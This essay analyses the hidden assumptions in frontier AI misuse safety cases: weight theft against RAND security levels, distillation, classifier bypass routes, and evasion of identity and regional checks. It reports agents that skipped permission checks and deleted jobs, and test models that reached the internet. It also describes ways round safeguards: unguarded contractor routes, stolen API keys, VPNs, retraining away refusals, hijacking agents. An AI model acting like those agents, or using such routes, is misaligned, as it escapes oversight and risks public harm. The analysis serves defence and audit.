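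The thief also escapes any limit on how much one customer can ask. Running the model takes only computing power and knowledge of its architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At that price, answers as long as a 100,000-word novel would cost less than 70 cents. Newer models may cost more to run, but the cost of training keeps most people from having a frontier model, and a thief doesn't pay it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

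M's refusals of dangerous requests, by contrast, are trained into its weights, so the thief gets them too. But the thief can also retrain M until it stops refusing. Developers remove refusals for their own tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4 in its trial of weapon planning. Models that anyone can download have the same weakness, and CBS News warns about them in the headline *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). Refusals might delay a thief, but a safety case shouldn't rely on them for longer than the retraining takes.

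A developer can repair most failures other than the loss of its model weights. It can improve a classifier after a jailbreak, close an account or cancel a key. When contractors improperly obtained a key in April 2026, they could access Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out, according to ai.rud.is. A developer can't cut off access to weights stored on someone else's computer. By 2024, RAND had identified at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The incidents it cites involved Meta and the French company Mistral.

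Theft also undermines the time limit on a safety case. M's case covers twelve months, after which the developer has to argue again that M is safe or withdraw it. The developer can't withdraw a stolen copy, which benefits from later improvements in prompting and software, and may not know that the copy exists. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and during that time the monitoring record in C2 would show no alarm.

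### When an inability argument survives theft

Branch A, the argument that M gives little help to anyone, doesn't depend on the weights staying with the developer. But it still holds after a theft only if the developer tested the versions of M that a thief could make.

M's trial, which had 80 volunteers, used the version of M that is sold. If M refused many of the volunteers' questions, the group with M might have scored no better than the group with only the internet either because M lacked the ability to help or because it had the ability but refused. Only the first explanation supports an inability argument. To tell the two explanations apart, the developer has to repeat the trial with a version of M that doesn't refuse.

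A determined thief could still have something more capable than that version. The thief might train it further on biology, connect it to specialist software, or give it to someone who knows which answers to trust. A developer that wants branch A to cover theft should test these possibilities as well, and state how much money and computing power it allowed for them, because an argument that covers a thief with $10,000 to spend on retraining may not cover one with $10 million.

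There has to be some limit, because with enough data and computing power a state could train almost any model to be dangerous, and the danger would then come mostly from the state's own work. A fair test measures what the theft contributed by comparing the modified M with the best model the same thief could have built from weights that are already public.

If a public model is already as capable as M, stealing M gives an attacker no new capability. For the same reason, RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has published it. According to ai.rud.is, open models such as GLM 5.3 are as capable as Mythos 5, but this is an opinion offered without test results, so a developer couldn't rely on it in a safety case.

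The same comparison makes the permanence of theft somewhat less alarming. In a few years, a model stolen today may be no better than those anyone can download for free. The theft therefore adds most to the danger while the stolen model is still ahead of the public ones, which is also when the developer is most likely to be relying on safeguards.

### RAND's scale of attackers and Security Levels

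Whether a developer can reasonably assume that its weights will stay with it depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND's study gave developers and governments a common scale for judging this. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security staff, AI company employees and specialists in insider threats, and defined five classes of attack according to the attackers' resources. Each class includes all the abilities of the classes before it. A system at a given Security Level should be able to withstand the matching class.

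| Class | Typical attacker | Approximate resources for one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime group or insider | Ten skilled people for several months, with up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people for a year, with up to $10 million | SL4 |
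| OC5 | Top state agency on a highest-priority operation | 1,000 people for years, with up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some, such as unpatched software and stolen passwords, are risks in any office. Others involve suppliers, bribery, physical entry or even military takeover. Strong protection against one category does little against the others, so a developer that describes excellent network security hasn't shown that the weights are safe from an attacker who works through a cleaner or an equipment supplier.

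Experts rated how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attackers, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). On eight of the 38 vectors, OC1 to OC3 all received a 1, which RAND interprets as likely infeasible, while OC4 or OC5 scored higher. Each protection belongs to the lowest Security Level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on the vector it blocks. Protections against those eight vectors therefore begin at SL4 or SL5, so a developer can fully meet SL3 without having any protection against them.

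These scores don't estimate the chance that someone will steal a frontier model, because the experts had in mind an average technology company with SL1 protection. They also counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. Each score covers a single operation by the most capable member of a class of attackers, and several operations are more likely to produce a success than one, as with repeated attempts to get past a filter.

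The estimates are least certain for the strongest attackers. RAND's experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and their views on bribery, physical access and supply chains varied widely. RAND also suspects that its assessments understate the threat, because researchers can study only discovered attacks. A developer might argue that stealing its weights would cost more than they are worth, but this argument is weak when the attacker is a state that has already paid for tools and staff it can reuse.

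RAND revised the study in June 2024, but only to add acknowledgments, correct the formatting and extend the appendix on attack vectors. The scores describe what was feasible at the time, and RAND warned that some could change substantially. AI may be changing them. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in 2026 with the help of a Claude model. A break-in falls far short of stealing weights, but if three people with a good model can do work that used to need ten, RAND's headcounts and budgets understate what an attacker can do.

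### Which attackers developers cover

Anthropic has applied its ASL-3 security standard since May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to ai.rud.is, the standard covers cybercriminal groups, hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause) and corporate espionage. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes two groups as out of scope: sophisticated insiders, and state attackers that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. In the report, Anthropic concedes that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet withstand such attackers.

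This admission is more useful than the February report's parenthesis because readers learn from it that the protection is inadequate against these groups, rather than only that the company declined to discuss them. But competitors' equal exposure is no evidence that the risk is low. If anything, it raises the risk, since a state that fails at one company can try another.

ASL-3, Anthropic's own standard, is easily confused with SL3, the third of RAND's security levels. SL3 is meant to stop attackers in RAND's OC3 class, which includes insiders such as disgruntled employees, but Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers ASL-3 covers. A developer could therefore meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

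The August report lists ten controls on access to the weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave the network, taking advantage of the size of frontier models. Copying a two-terabyte file would take more than two days at ten megabytes a second and 23 days at one megabyte a second, which gives the security team time to notice. Other controls require two people to approve access to the weights, allow only approved programs to run, and make staff with privileged cloud accounts prove their identity again every hour.

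Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but it redacted the caveats from the public version, which also doesn't identify the six controls. The redaction is reasonable because a published list of weaknesses would help a thief. But an outside reader can't tell whether the limit on outgoing data, for example, applies to every server that holds the weights or only to most of them. Somebody with access to the full text has to judge whether the controls work.

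Anthropic also expects protection to become harder, for three reasons summarised by ai.rud.is. The company keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies. Attackers' abilities, helped by better models, are growing faster than defences. As the company closes other ways to use its models without safeguards, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. Any of these could make a safety case that was sound when Anthropic wrote it fail within its period of validity, even if the controls stay the same.

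Models that a company never releases need the same protection as released ones. The August report describes an internal model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi argues that the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and that ASL-3 precautions are inadequate for it. Keeping a model internal removes the risk from customers, but it doesn't protect the weights from theft, and the public can't test the model to learn what a thief would gain.

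Google DeepMind states its security targets using RAND's security levels. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework recommend protection broadly in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could automate AI research. SL2 is meant to withstand a lone professional, so Google's target for biological weapons does not cover organised criminals, whom Anthropic says its own security covers. The target is a recommended minimum, and Google's actual security may be much better.

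OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework also requires stronger security once a model reaches "High" capability. It describes this security mainly by types of control, such as access management and audits, and doesn't list which attackers the controls should or shouldn't stop. This makes it hard to compare with the other two, and a reviewer would have to ask OpenAI which of RAND's attacker classes it believes its controls can withstand.

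### The security reviews reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The report relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters.

The one person who spoke on the record was Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied the companies' security practices. She told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Her statement makes the report more credible, but outsiders can't learn from it what the assessors examined or which protections they found missing.

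Anthropic told the newspaper that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, adds that Anthropic disputed how the article characterised the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. The other two accounts omit this objection and mention RAND only as the author of the scale. None of the three includes a reply from OpenAI.

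Anthropic's objection is serious if it is accurate. Reviewers without inside access to a company may miss weaknesses as well as protections that it keeps secret, so the true level of protection could be higher or lower than they estimate. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by giving a trusted reviewer inside access.

Most coverage focused on Chinese and other state hackers, but Anthropic had already conceded that it couldn't stop the most capable of those. The placement of companies at SL3 "or just below" is more damaging to its safety case. A company at SL3 should withstand a cybercrime group, so a company below that level may be failing against attackers it claims to cover. Gupta reads the placement as a sign that current protections can deter cybercriminals, which would follow if the companies were at SL3 but is less clear if they are below it.

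Moving up the scale is difficult. Rosen told the Financial Times that stronger protection would require isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow the companies' work. Isolation is especially hard because customers expect online access to the models at any hour. Rosen also thinks the companies need government help, including classified assessments of the threat. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the companies could do much more and that governments should require them to.

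In the same week, the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although a joint statement with other officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. A state that wants those discoveries has another reason to try to steal the models that can make them.

### Distillation

Distillation is training one model on another's answers. Developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, and a competitor can use it to copy someone else's. RAND includes it in its 38 attack vectors because its study covers mimicking the weights as well as stealing them.

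C1 and C2 in M's safety case could both be true while a competitor distils M. No one person can copy the weights and nobody has taken them, so server monitoring has nothing to detect. But some of M's abilities are now in another company's model, which doesn't have M's classifier or account team. The unstated assumption is that nobody can get M's abilities without getting its weights.

thezvi quotes Anthropic's definition of a distillation attack as the "unauthorized, systematic extraction" of a model's outputs to train a separate model, by getting around controls such as regional restrictions. This has already happened with Anthropic's most capable class of models. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), only one of the misuse cases it describes involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that was a case of illicit distillation. Anthropic has a commercial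 interest in making such an accusation, but it also has the account records that outsiders lack.

Other kinds of unauthorised access can serve the same purpose. After contractors gained access to Mythos Preview in April, thezvi thought weapons work was unlikely and worried far more that they had used the access for distillation.

#### How much of the dangerous ability is copied

A distilled model usually inherits only part of the original's ability. One way to measure that part is to test the original, the second model before it learns from the original's answers, and the second model afterwards:

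share of the gap closed = (after − before) / (original − before)

Suppose that M scores 80 on a set of difficult biology tasks and that a competitor's model scores 40 before distillation and 55 afterwards. Distillation has closed 15 points of the 40-point gap, or 37.5%. This percentage is an imperfect measure of danger. If making a weapon depends on one hard step, the competitor's model may be nearly as dangerous as M or almost harmless, depending on whether it has learned that step.

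A competitor can train only on answers that M gives, so a classifier that blocks dangerous answers limits the copying of dangerous knowledge more than the copying of general skill. If the classifier works, the competitor's collection contains few direct answers about weapons. It may still contain plenty of skilled reasoning about ordinary biology, computer code and long tasks, which the competitor can combine with specialist data from elsewhere.

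Anthropic has tested some of this, according to ai.rud.is. It counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker obtains roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them produces a real improvement on tests involving long coding, cyberattack or biology tasks. To make the transcripts less useful for training, Anthropic shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. It also uses a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to shorten and paraphrase notes of 50 to 500 tokens that the main model writes between tool uses.

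The company then trained other models on transcripts from its live service to see how much they improved. With the defences in place, the models improved clearly less on coding and cyberattack tests, but the results were mixed on biology, the field that matters most for a safety case like M's. This may be because a biology answer is useful for its facts, which survive a paraphrase, while skill at coding depends more on seeing each step of the work.

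These defences covered only Fable 5 as of mid-July, and a bug weakened one of them on one part of the service for a few days after launch. Anthropic describes their resistance to deliberate evasion as "not yet highly robust". Its experiments are also limited because they did not include an adversary. A competitor can choose questions that draw out the skills it wants and try again after seeing which answers improved its model the most.

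The developer could measure the remaining risk by distilling M itself. It would train a strong public model on answers from M's guarded service, remove that model's refusals, and repeat the uplift trial with trained biologists. If the biologists did no better with the distilled model than with the original public one, the developer would have some evidence that this kind of copying adds little. If they did better, the safety case would need a limit on how many answers any competitor can collect, and evidence that the account team can enforce that limit across many accounts.

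Success there would give attackers more reason to target branch C, through the incentive that Anthropic describes. A competitor that can no longer learn much from M's answers has more reason to want the weights, and so does a criminal who can no longer get past the classifier. When the developer strengthens branch B, it should therefore re-estimate how likely branch C is to hold instead of reusing last year's estimate.

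## The assumption that safeguards cover every way to reach the model

Someone may be able to use the model without its safeguards even if the weights never leave the developer's servers. A developer's tests measure how well a blocking classifier works when it runs, but the safety case also depends on the classifier running on every request, as the audit of the invented model M found. This premise is easy to leave out because it is plainly true of the product the testers used.

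Suppose M's classifier stops 99% of harmful requests but runs on only 98% of traffic. If harmful requests were equally common everywhere, the developer would still stop about 97% of them. But an attacker who finds the unguarded 2% will send everything there, and the classifier will stop none of it. If d(r) is the share of harmful requests that the safeguards stop on route r, then:

protection against an attacker = the smallest d(r) among the routes open to that attacker

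That figure may be 99% for someone with only a public account, but it is zero for a contractor who can use an unguarded platform. It stays at zero for the contractor even if the developer improves the classifier to 99.9%. An average over all traffic hides this difference, especially when the unguarded platform carries little of it.

### The routes to count

A safety case that relies on classifiers should account for at least seven kinds of route.

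| Route | Who can use it | Why its safeguards may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Public app | Anyone with an account | The app may have filters that other routes lack |
| Programming interface (API) | Businesses and programmers who connect their own software | Requests bypass the app and its filters |
| Cloud resellers | Customers of other companies' clouds | Another company runs the servers |
| Trusted-customer exemptions | Approved organisations | The developer loosens the classifier on purpose |
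| Internal tools | Staff, and the software agents they start | Staff may use a model before its safeguards are ready |
| Data-labelling platforms | Contractors who rate answers | Some rating work needs unfiltered answers |
| Test environments | The developer's testers, outside laboratories, government institutes | Testers remove safeguards to measure what the model can do |

The same model can have different safeguards in an app than through an API. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025, both used the API. Anthropic cautioned that many of its findings would not apply to ChatGPT, which can have instructions and safety filters that OpenAI's API lacks. By the same reasoning, a developer that tests only its app has little evidence about its API. Each company also relaxed some filters so that the tests could run, which gave the other's staff a route with weaker safeguards.

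In a test environment, the safety case usually has to rely on isolation instead of filters. That isolation failed in four cybersecurity evaluations built by one outside partner. The models ran without the released versions' cyber safeguards, a practice Anthropic describes as standard for such tests, and a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet. The danger came from the models' own actions rather than an attacker, but the incidents show how long a route can stay open unnoticed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one of the four happened in January and Anthropic did not find it until August.

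Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use the models, but unevenly. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor checks a quarter of the consequential actions that models take through common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal API traffic that involves tools. In one incident, an employee whose model use was neither logged nor monitored started an agent on a cluster with very sensitive resources. That agent launched others that skipped permission checks, and the company found out only because one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic built this monitoring to catch misbehaving models, but its gaps could also prevent the company from detecting an employee's misconduct.

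Safeguards can also differ between models on the same route, so the developer has to check every combination of route and model. With seven routes and five models, there are 35 combinations. Anthropic's February comparison of two clouds with its own service covered three routes, all of them for customers.

### Eleven months without blocking classifiers

Developers train models partly on feedback from paid contractors, who talk to a model and rate its answers. At Anthropic, these contractors work through outside vendors, and all their traffic on the feedback platforms bypassed the classifiers that block biological weapons content. According to the August 2026 risk report, the gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first released models with these classifiers, to April 2026.

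About 50,000 people had this access and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate fixed answers. The vendors vetted them, but Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have stopped even "CB-1 threat actors", its label for people seeking known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In a footnote, Anthropic adds that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have found work at one of the vendors. A job in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to get harmful answers out of a model, would have been enough to get this access.

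The gap came from a single flag attached to requests, which Anthropic intended only for internal use. Traffic from the feedback platforms carried the flag, which turned off both blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have caught. No alarm reached a reviewer, and nobody could find a dangerous conversation later without going back to the raw transcripts. thezvi now thinks that when people claim to have got around the classifiers, there is a good chance they literally went around them without needing a jailbreak.

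The failed premise was that traffic marked as internal came only from people Anthropic had vetted. In February, Anthropic listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among its protections. The 50,000 contractors were in effect also exempt users, but Anthropic had left their vetting to the vendors.

An auditor could have exposed this by asking which requests can reach the model with the classifier off, and who can send them. To answer, an engineer would have had to find every setting that disables the classifier and list the systems that use those settings. The feedback platforms would have been on that list even if nobody had thought of them as a risk.

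The argument also depended on the assumption that someone would notice if the classifier stopped running. A log that contains only alarms can't support this assumption, because it looks the same when the classifier is off as when nobody asks for anything dangerous. The developer also needs a record of each time the classifier ran, to compare with the log of the model's answers. A simpler test is to send a harmless phrase through each route every day, using a phrase that the classifier must always block. An auditor could also have asked why contractors whose job was to request harmful answers never set off an alarm.

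### What the later review found

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the affected conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming.

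Employees then read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming group. They found nothing that was clearly worrying misuse, but a handful of conversations could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The first stage was broad, so it would probably have caught a contractor who openly asked for help with a weapon. The review is weaker evidence about a careful attacker. All but 62 of the 440 transcripts were red-teaming, and staff read 30 of those 378. If ten of the 378 had been real attempts disguised as red-teaming, a random sample of 30 would have had a 43% chance of missing them all. Yet Anthropic itself names red-teaming work as a way in for an attacker. Reading the other 348 would have taken little work for a company checking 133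 million exchanges.

Splitting questions across several conversations would also have made an attacker harder to find. Anthropic wants to keep customers' data for longer because the requests behind a weapons project may each look harmless and reveal their purpose only when seen together. If the reviewers judged each transcript separately, they could have missed that purpose for the same reason. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need only dozens of queries, and the average contractor had 2,660 exchanges, so the fact that conversations were short is less reassuring.

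Anthropic's reasoning also assumes that useful help takes weeks of repeated questions. thezvi disagrees, because someone who is stuck on one step might need only one good answer. That seems plausible for a trained biologist and less so for a beginner, who is likely to be stuck on many steps.

Finally, the result depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could estimate this by planting known examples among the transcripts and counting how many the model flags. Accounts of the review also differ slightly on its coverage. The Next Web describes it as covering every human turn in the period, while ai.rud.is refers to retained transcripts, which would leave out any that Anthropic had deleted.

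### Why finding no misuse doesn't make the assumption safe

Even a perfect review could show only that nobody had misused the platforms, not that Anthropic had been right to assume they were covered or that the vendors' vetting would have stopped an attacker.

Suppose that one person in a million wants to build a biological weapon (an invented figure). If the 50,000 contractors were a random sample of people, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one of them wanted to. A company that hired anyone who applied and ran no classifiers would therefore find no misuse about 95% of the time. A clean review is thus weak evidence that the vetting worked. It scores about 0.025 on the measure from the audit, where strong evidence scores close to 1.

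The same calculation supports Anthropic's view that the gap probably did no harm, because very few people want such weapons. But the calculation holds only while the gap is secret. An attacker who knows of a platform without classifiers has a reason to apply for a job there, so the contractors are no longer a random sample.

Anthropic could therefore find no clear misuse and still correct its February risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons from very low to low, or to "low but not negligible" in Clubic's account. The company has learned that its February protections were weaker than it thought, though neither they nor the models have changed since. It attaches no numbers to these ratings, so readers can't tell how much risk it thinks the gap added.

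A second rating also rose, for reasons unrelated to the contractors. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that models themselves act harmfully, from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic also concluded that similar problems are now more likely to exist without its knowledge. This seems right, and thezvi considers it the right concern. The gap had existed for about nine months when Anthropic published its February report, and the company didn't find it while writing the report. Anthropic says it disclosed the failure partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gap. According to The Next Web, no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Those companies may have complete coverage, or they may not have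 checked.

### The contractors' API key

In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to a second failure on the same platforms. A few of the vendors' contractors had found a flaw that let them take an API key, a secret code that lets software send requests to a model. They used the key to reach models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, which ran on this route without the classifiers meant to block biology-related requests.

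The route was open for several weeks, and it reached Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic responded in 90 minutes and closed the flaw the same day, but only after an outsider reported it. A safety case that relies on quick containment also needs evidence that the developer would detect a flaw quickly.

The contractors did not take any weights, reach customer data or breach the company's core networks. ai.rud.is adds that their access ran through the vendors' environment, not the API that customers use. These facts matter much more for claims about theft and privacy than for a claim about biological weapons, because the model's answers are enough to cause that kind of harm and the contractors could get them. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low, according to thezvi.

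The assumption that contractors could use only the models their tasks required was false. The platform may have shown them only those models, but the key was not restricted to them. For every platform, an auditor should ask which models a person could reach with its credentials, from where, and with which safeguards running. The contractors would have gained very little by taking the key if it had worked only for the assigned models and only from the platform's own servers.

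Turning the classifiers back on for the feedback platforms might not have prevented this, since a stolen key can give access by another route. Limiting the key would not have affected the 50,000 people who already had unfiltered access through their normal work. M's auditor would therefore record two assumptions, one about which traffic the classifiers cover and one about what each credential gives access to.

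### Knowing who the users are

Some safeguards work only if the developer knows who is sending a request. A ban is useful only if the developer recognises a banned user who returns under another name. Regional restrictions depend on knowing where users are, and exemptions for trusted researchers depend on knowing that the researcher is the one typing.

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 gives reasons to doubt that developers know their safeguards cover every way to reach the model. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the report describes five cases of biological research in which users got around regional blocks and tried to disguise the purpose of their work. Over 30 days, the company identified about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning activity.

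*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a case from May in which a user affiliated with a military research institute asked Claude for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Claude refused, and the user then used VPNs, which hide a computer's location, to query less restricted models.

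Anthropic chose the most notable cases and could include only those it had detected, so the cases don't show how often evasion succeeds. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic could not be certain whether they intended harm or were doing legitimate research. An identity check would not resolve this, because a real scientist at a real institute would pass it whatever the purpose of the work. A regional block keeps out honest scientists in the blocked region and lets in anyone who can appear to be somewhere else.

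Anthropic responded by banning accounts, blocking proxy networks, and limiting suspicious accounts to older models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. For the limited accounts, the company now depends on an inability argument, because it considers the models those users can still reach too weak to be dangerous. That argument has some basis. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so the safeguards on its older models mostly aimed to stop novices from recreating known weapons.

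But the scientist in the chikungunya case wanted the less restricted models, and presumably expected them to be useful. If better tools make an old model more helpful to experts, the developer will have moved the users it suspects most to a route with weaker safeguards. It should therefore keep retesting old models for as long as it sends these users to them.

#### When someone else takes over an account

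An identity check can also fail to prevent misuse after correctly verifying a customer, because it doesn't check who later holds the customer's key. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion, stole one target's AI API keys from that target's software vendors. Anthropic found that they used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests sent with the key would have appeared to come from its owner.

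Anthropic says it caught several attacks made through compromised accounts or keys only by examining many requests over time, so it is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. This would help, but Anthropic expects a weapons project to take weeks or months, so a 30-day record might contain only part of it. Some customers have arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data, and ai.rud.is predicts that organisations in highly regulated fields will leave if they lose that option. A safety case that relies on spotting patterns across requests should state which customers' requests the developer can't link together.

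#### Exemptions for trusted customers

Some legitimate biologists need answers that a classifier would block, so developers exempt trusted customers from it. For these customers, the classifier's test results no longer support the safety case. The developer needs other evidence that it chose the right people, that only those people use the exemption, and that they use it for the approved work.

Suppose M's developer exempts 200 laboratories after checking the director of each. If 30 people at each laboratory can use the account, the developer has exempted 6,000 people but checked only 200. Someone who steals a laboratory's key also gets its exemption. Invitation-only access, which Anthropic uses for Mythos 5, keeps the number of organisations small, but it does not determine how many people in each one can use the model or how well they protect their keys.

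Anthropic has also considered prompt injection, in which an outsider hijacks an exempt agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. It rates meaningful help with biological weapons by this route as extremely unlikely, partly because anyone who could reliably hijack exempt agents could more easily do so on a larger scale to get free use of AI for ordinary work. Anthropic knows of no significant operation of that kind that has succeeded. This is fair evidence that large-scale hijacking is hard, but weaker evidence about an attacker who needs only one agent. Criminals also may not have bothered with hijacking because stolen keys already give them free use.

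The developer can turn off blocking for a vetted laboratory while still recording what the classifier would have stopped, and have someone compare those records with the project it approved. Anthropic's internal flag made this comparison impossible on the feedback platforms because it turned off blocking and recording together. With separate controls, a customer that won't let the developer keep any records would have to choose between that privacy and the exemption.

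## The assumption that people use the model as intended

Even if the weights are secure and every request passes through the safeguards, a developer still has to make assumptions about how users will behave. M's safeguards work partly by slowing attackers down, and they succeed only if most attackers give up before getting all the help they need. Developers can't learn how long people will keep trying from any test of M.

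Assumptions about intended use enter a safety case in several forms, most visibly the usage policy, in which the developer tells customers what they may not do. The policy helps to define misuse and justify a ban, but it isn't evidence that misuse is rare, because someone planning an attack will accept it too.

Intended use is also part of the setting in which the developer tested the model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts a British military definition that limits a safety case to "a given application in a given environment". If the developer tested M as a chat assistant that answers one question at a time, the evidence is about that environment. A customer who connects M to laboratory software, or runs ten copies at once, is using it in a different environment, perhaps without breaking any rule.

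This assumption is hardest to spot when it takes the form of a guess about how many people will attempt misuse and how hard they will try. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes attackers' willingness an explicit input, separate from their capability and the damage they do. It concludes that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite exploits, worms that damage data would plausibly cost the world billions of dollars more each year. A reader who agrees about what the AI can do, but thinks few of those attackers want to release a worm, would reach a much lower figure.

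### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) turns these guesses into a calculation. Its hypothetical developer has a model that could help with large-scale harm, so the safety case has to rely on safeguards. The adversary is a novice, meaning one person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

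The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, checks customers' identities, runs classifiers on every request and answer, and bans people who keep making suspicious requests. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks and retrains its models every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it knows about.

To measure how well the safeguards work, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps toward causing harm. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer these requests despite the safeguards, and the developer records how many answers each red-teamer has obtained over time. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). Real bans would keep interrupting the test, so the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals. It bases the added time on the results of a separate red team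 that tries to get past the identity checks.

The uplift model combines the red team's result with estimates from experts on the threat.

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts in a year | Threat experts |
| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt | Threat experts |
| f_T(t) | How the time that attackers will invest is distributed | Threat experts |
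| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the model | Threat experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the unguarded model | Threat experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per day with the unguarded model | Threat experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Time spent evading safeguards to get r answers | Red team |

In each scenario, the yearly risk is the number of attempts times the damage times the average chance of success:

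R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

The uplift is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk with no model. (The printed formula for the risk with no model contains p_pre, apparently by mistake, since the text defines p_none for that purpose.) The safeguards enter only as a delay:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker therefore reaches the same chance of success with the guarded model as with the unguarded one, but E(r) later.

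Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an attack needs 60 answers from M and a novice can use three a day, the rate in the example case. With an unguarded M, the work takes 20 days. The developer extrapolates from its red team's results that getting 60 answers past the safeguards adds 175 days, for a total of 195. Without M, gathering the same information takes 200 days. Everyone who finishes has the same small chance of success.

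Suppose an attack takes 200 days without M and 195 days with the guarded M. If 10% of attackers would persist for 200 days and 10.5% for 195, the guarded M raises the risk by 5%, which is within the developer's limit of 10%. But if real attackers need only 80 days to evade the safeguards, they finish the attack in 100 days. If 32% would persist that long, the risk is more than three times the level without M. The safety case's top claim then fails, even though M and its safeguards have not changed.

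Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than no model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, contributed to the work. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as one possible way to connect safeguard tests to release decisions.

### Monitoring and response after release

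The developer in the example keeps its red team working after release. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues check whether repairing the safeguards within a month is fast enough by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that makes them useless. In their example, the risk crosses the limit three months after the jailbreak appears, because attackers still need time to finish their projects. The month for repairs starts only when the developer identifies the problem, so the developer has about two months to notice it. That may be enough time for a jailbreak posted on a public forum but too little for one that a small group keeps secret, though a secret jailbreak also helps fewer people.

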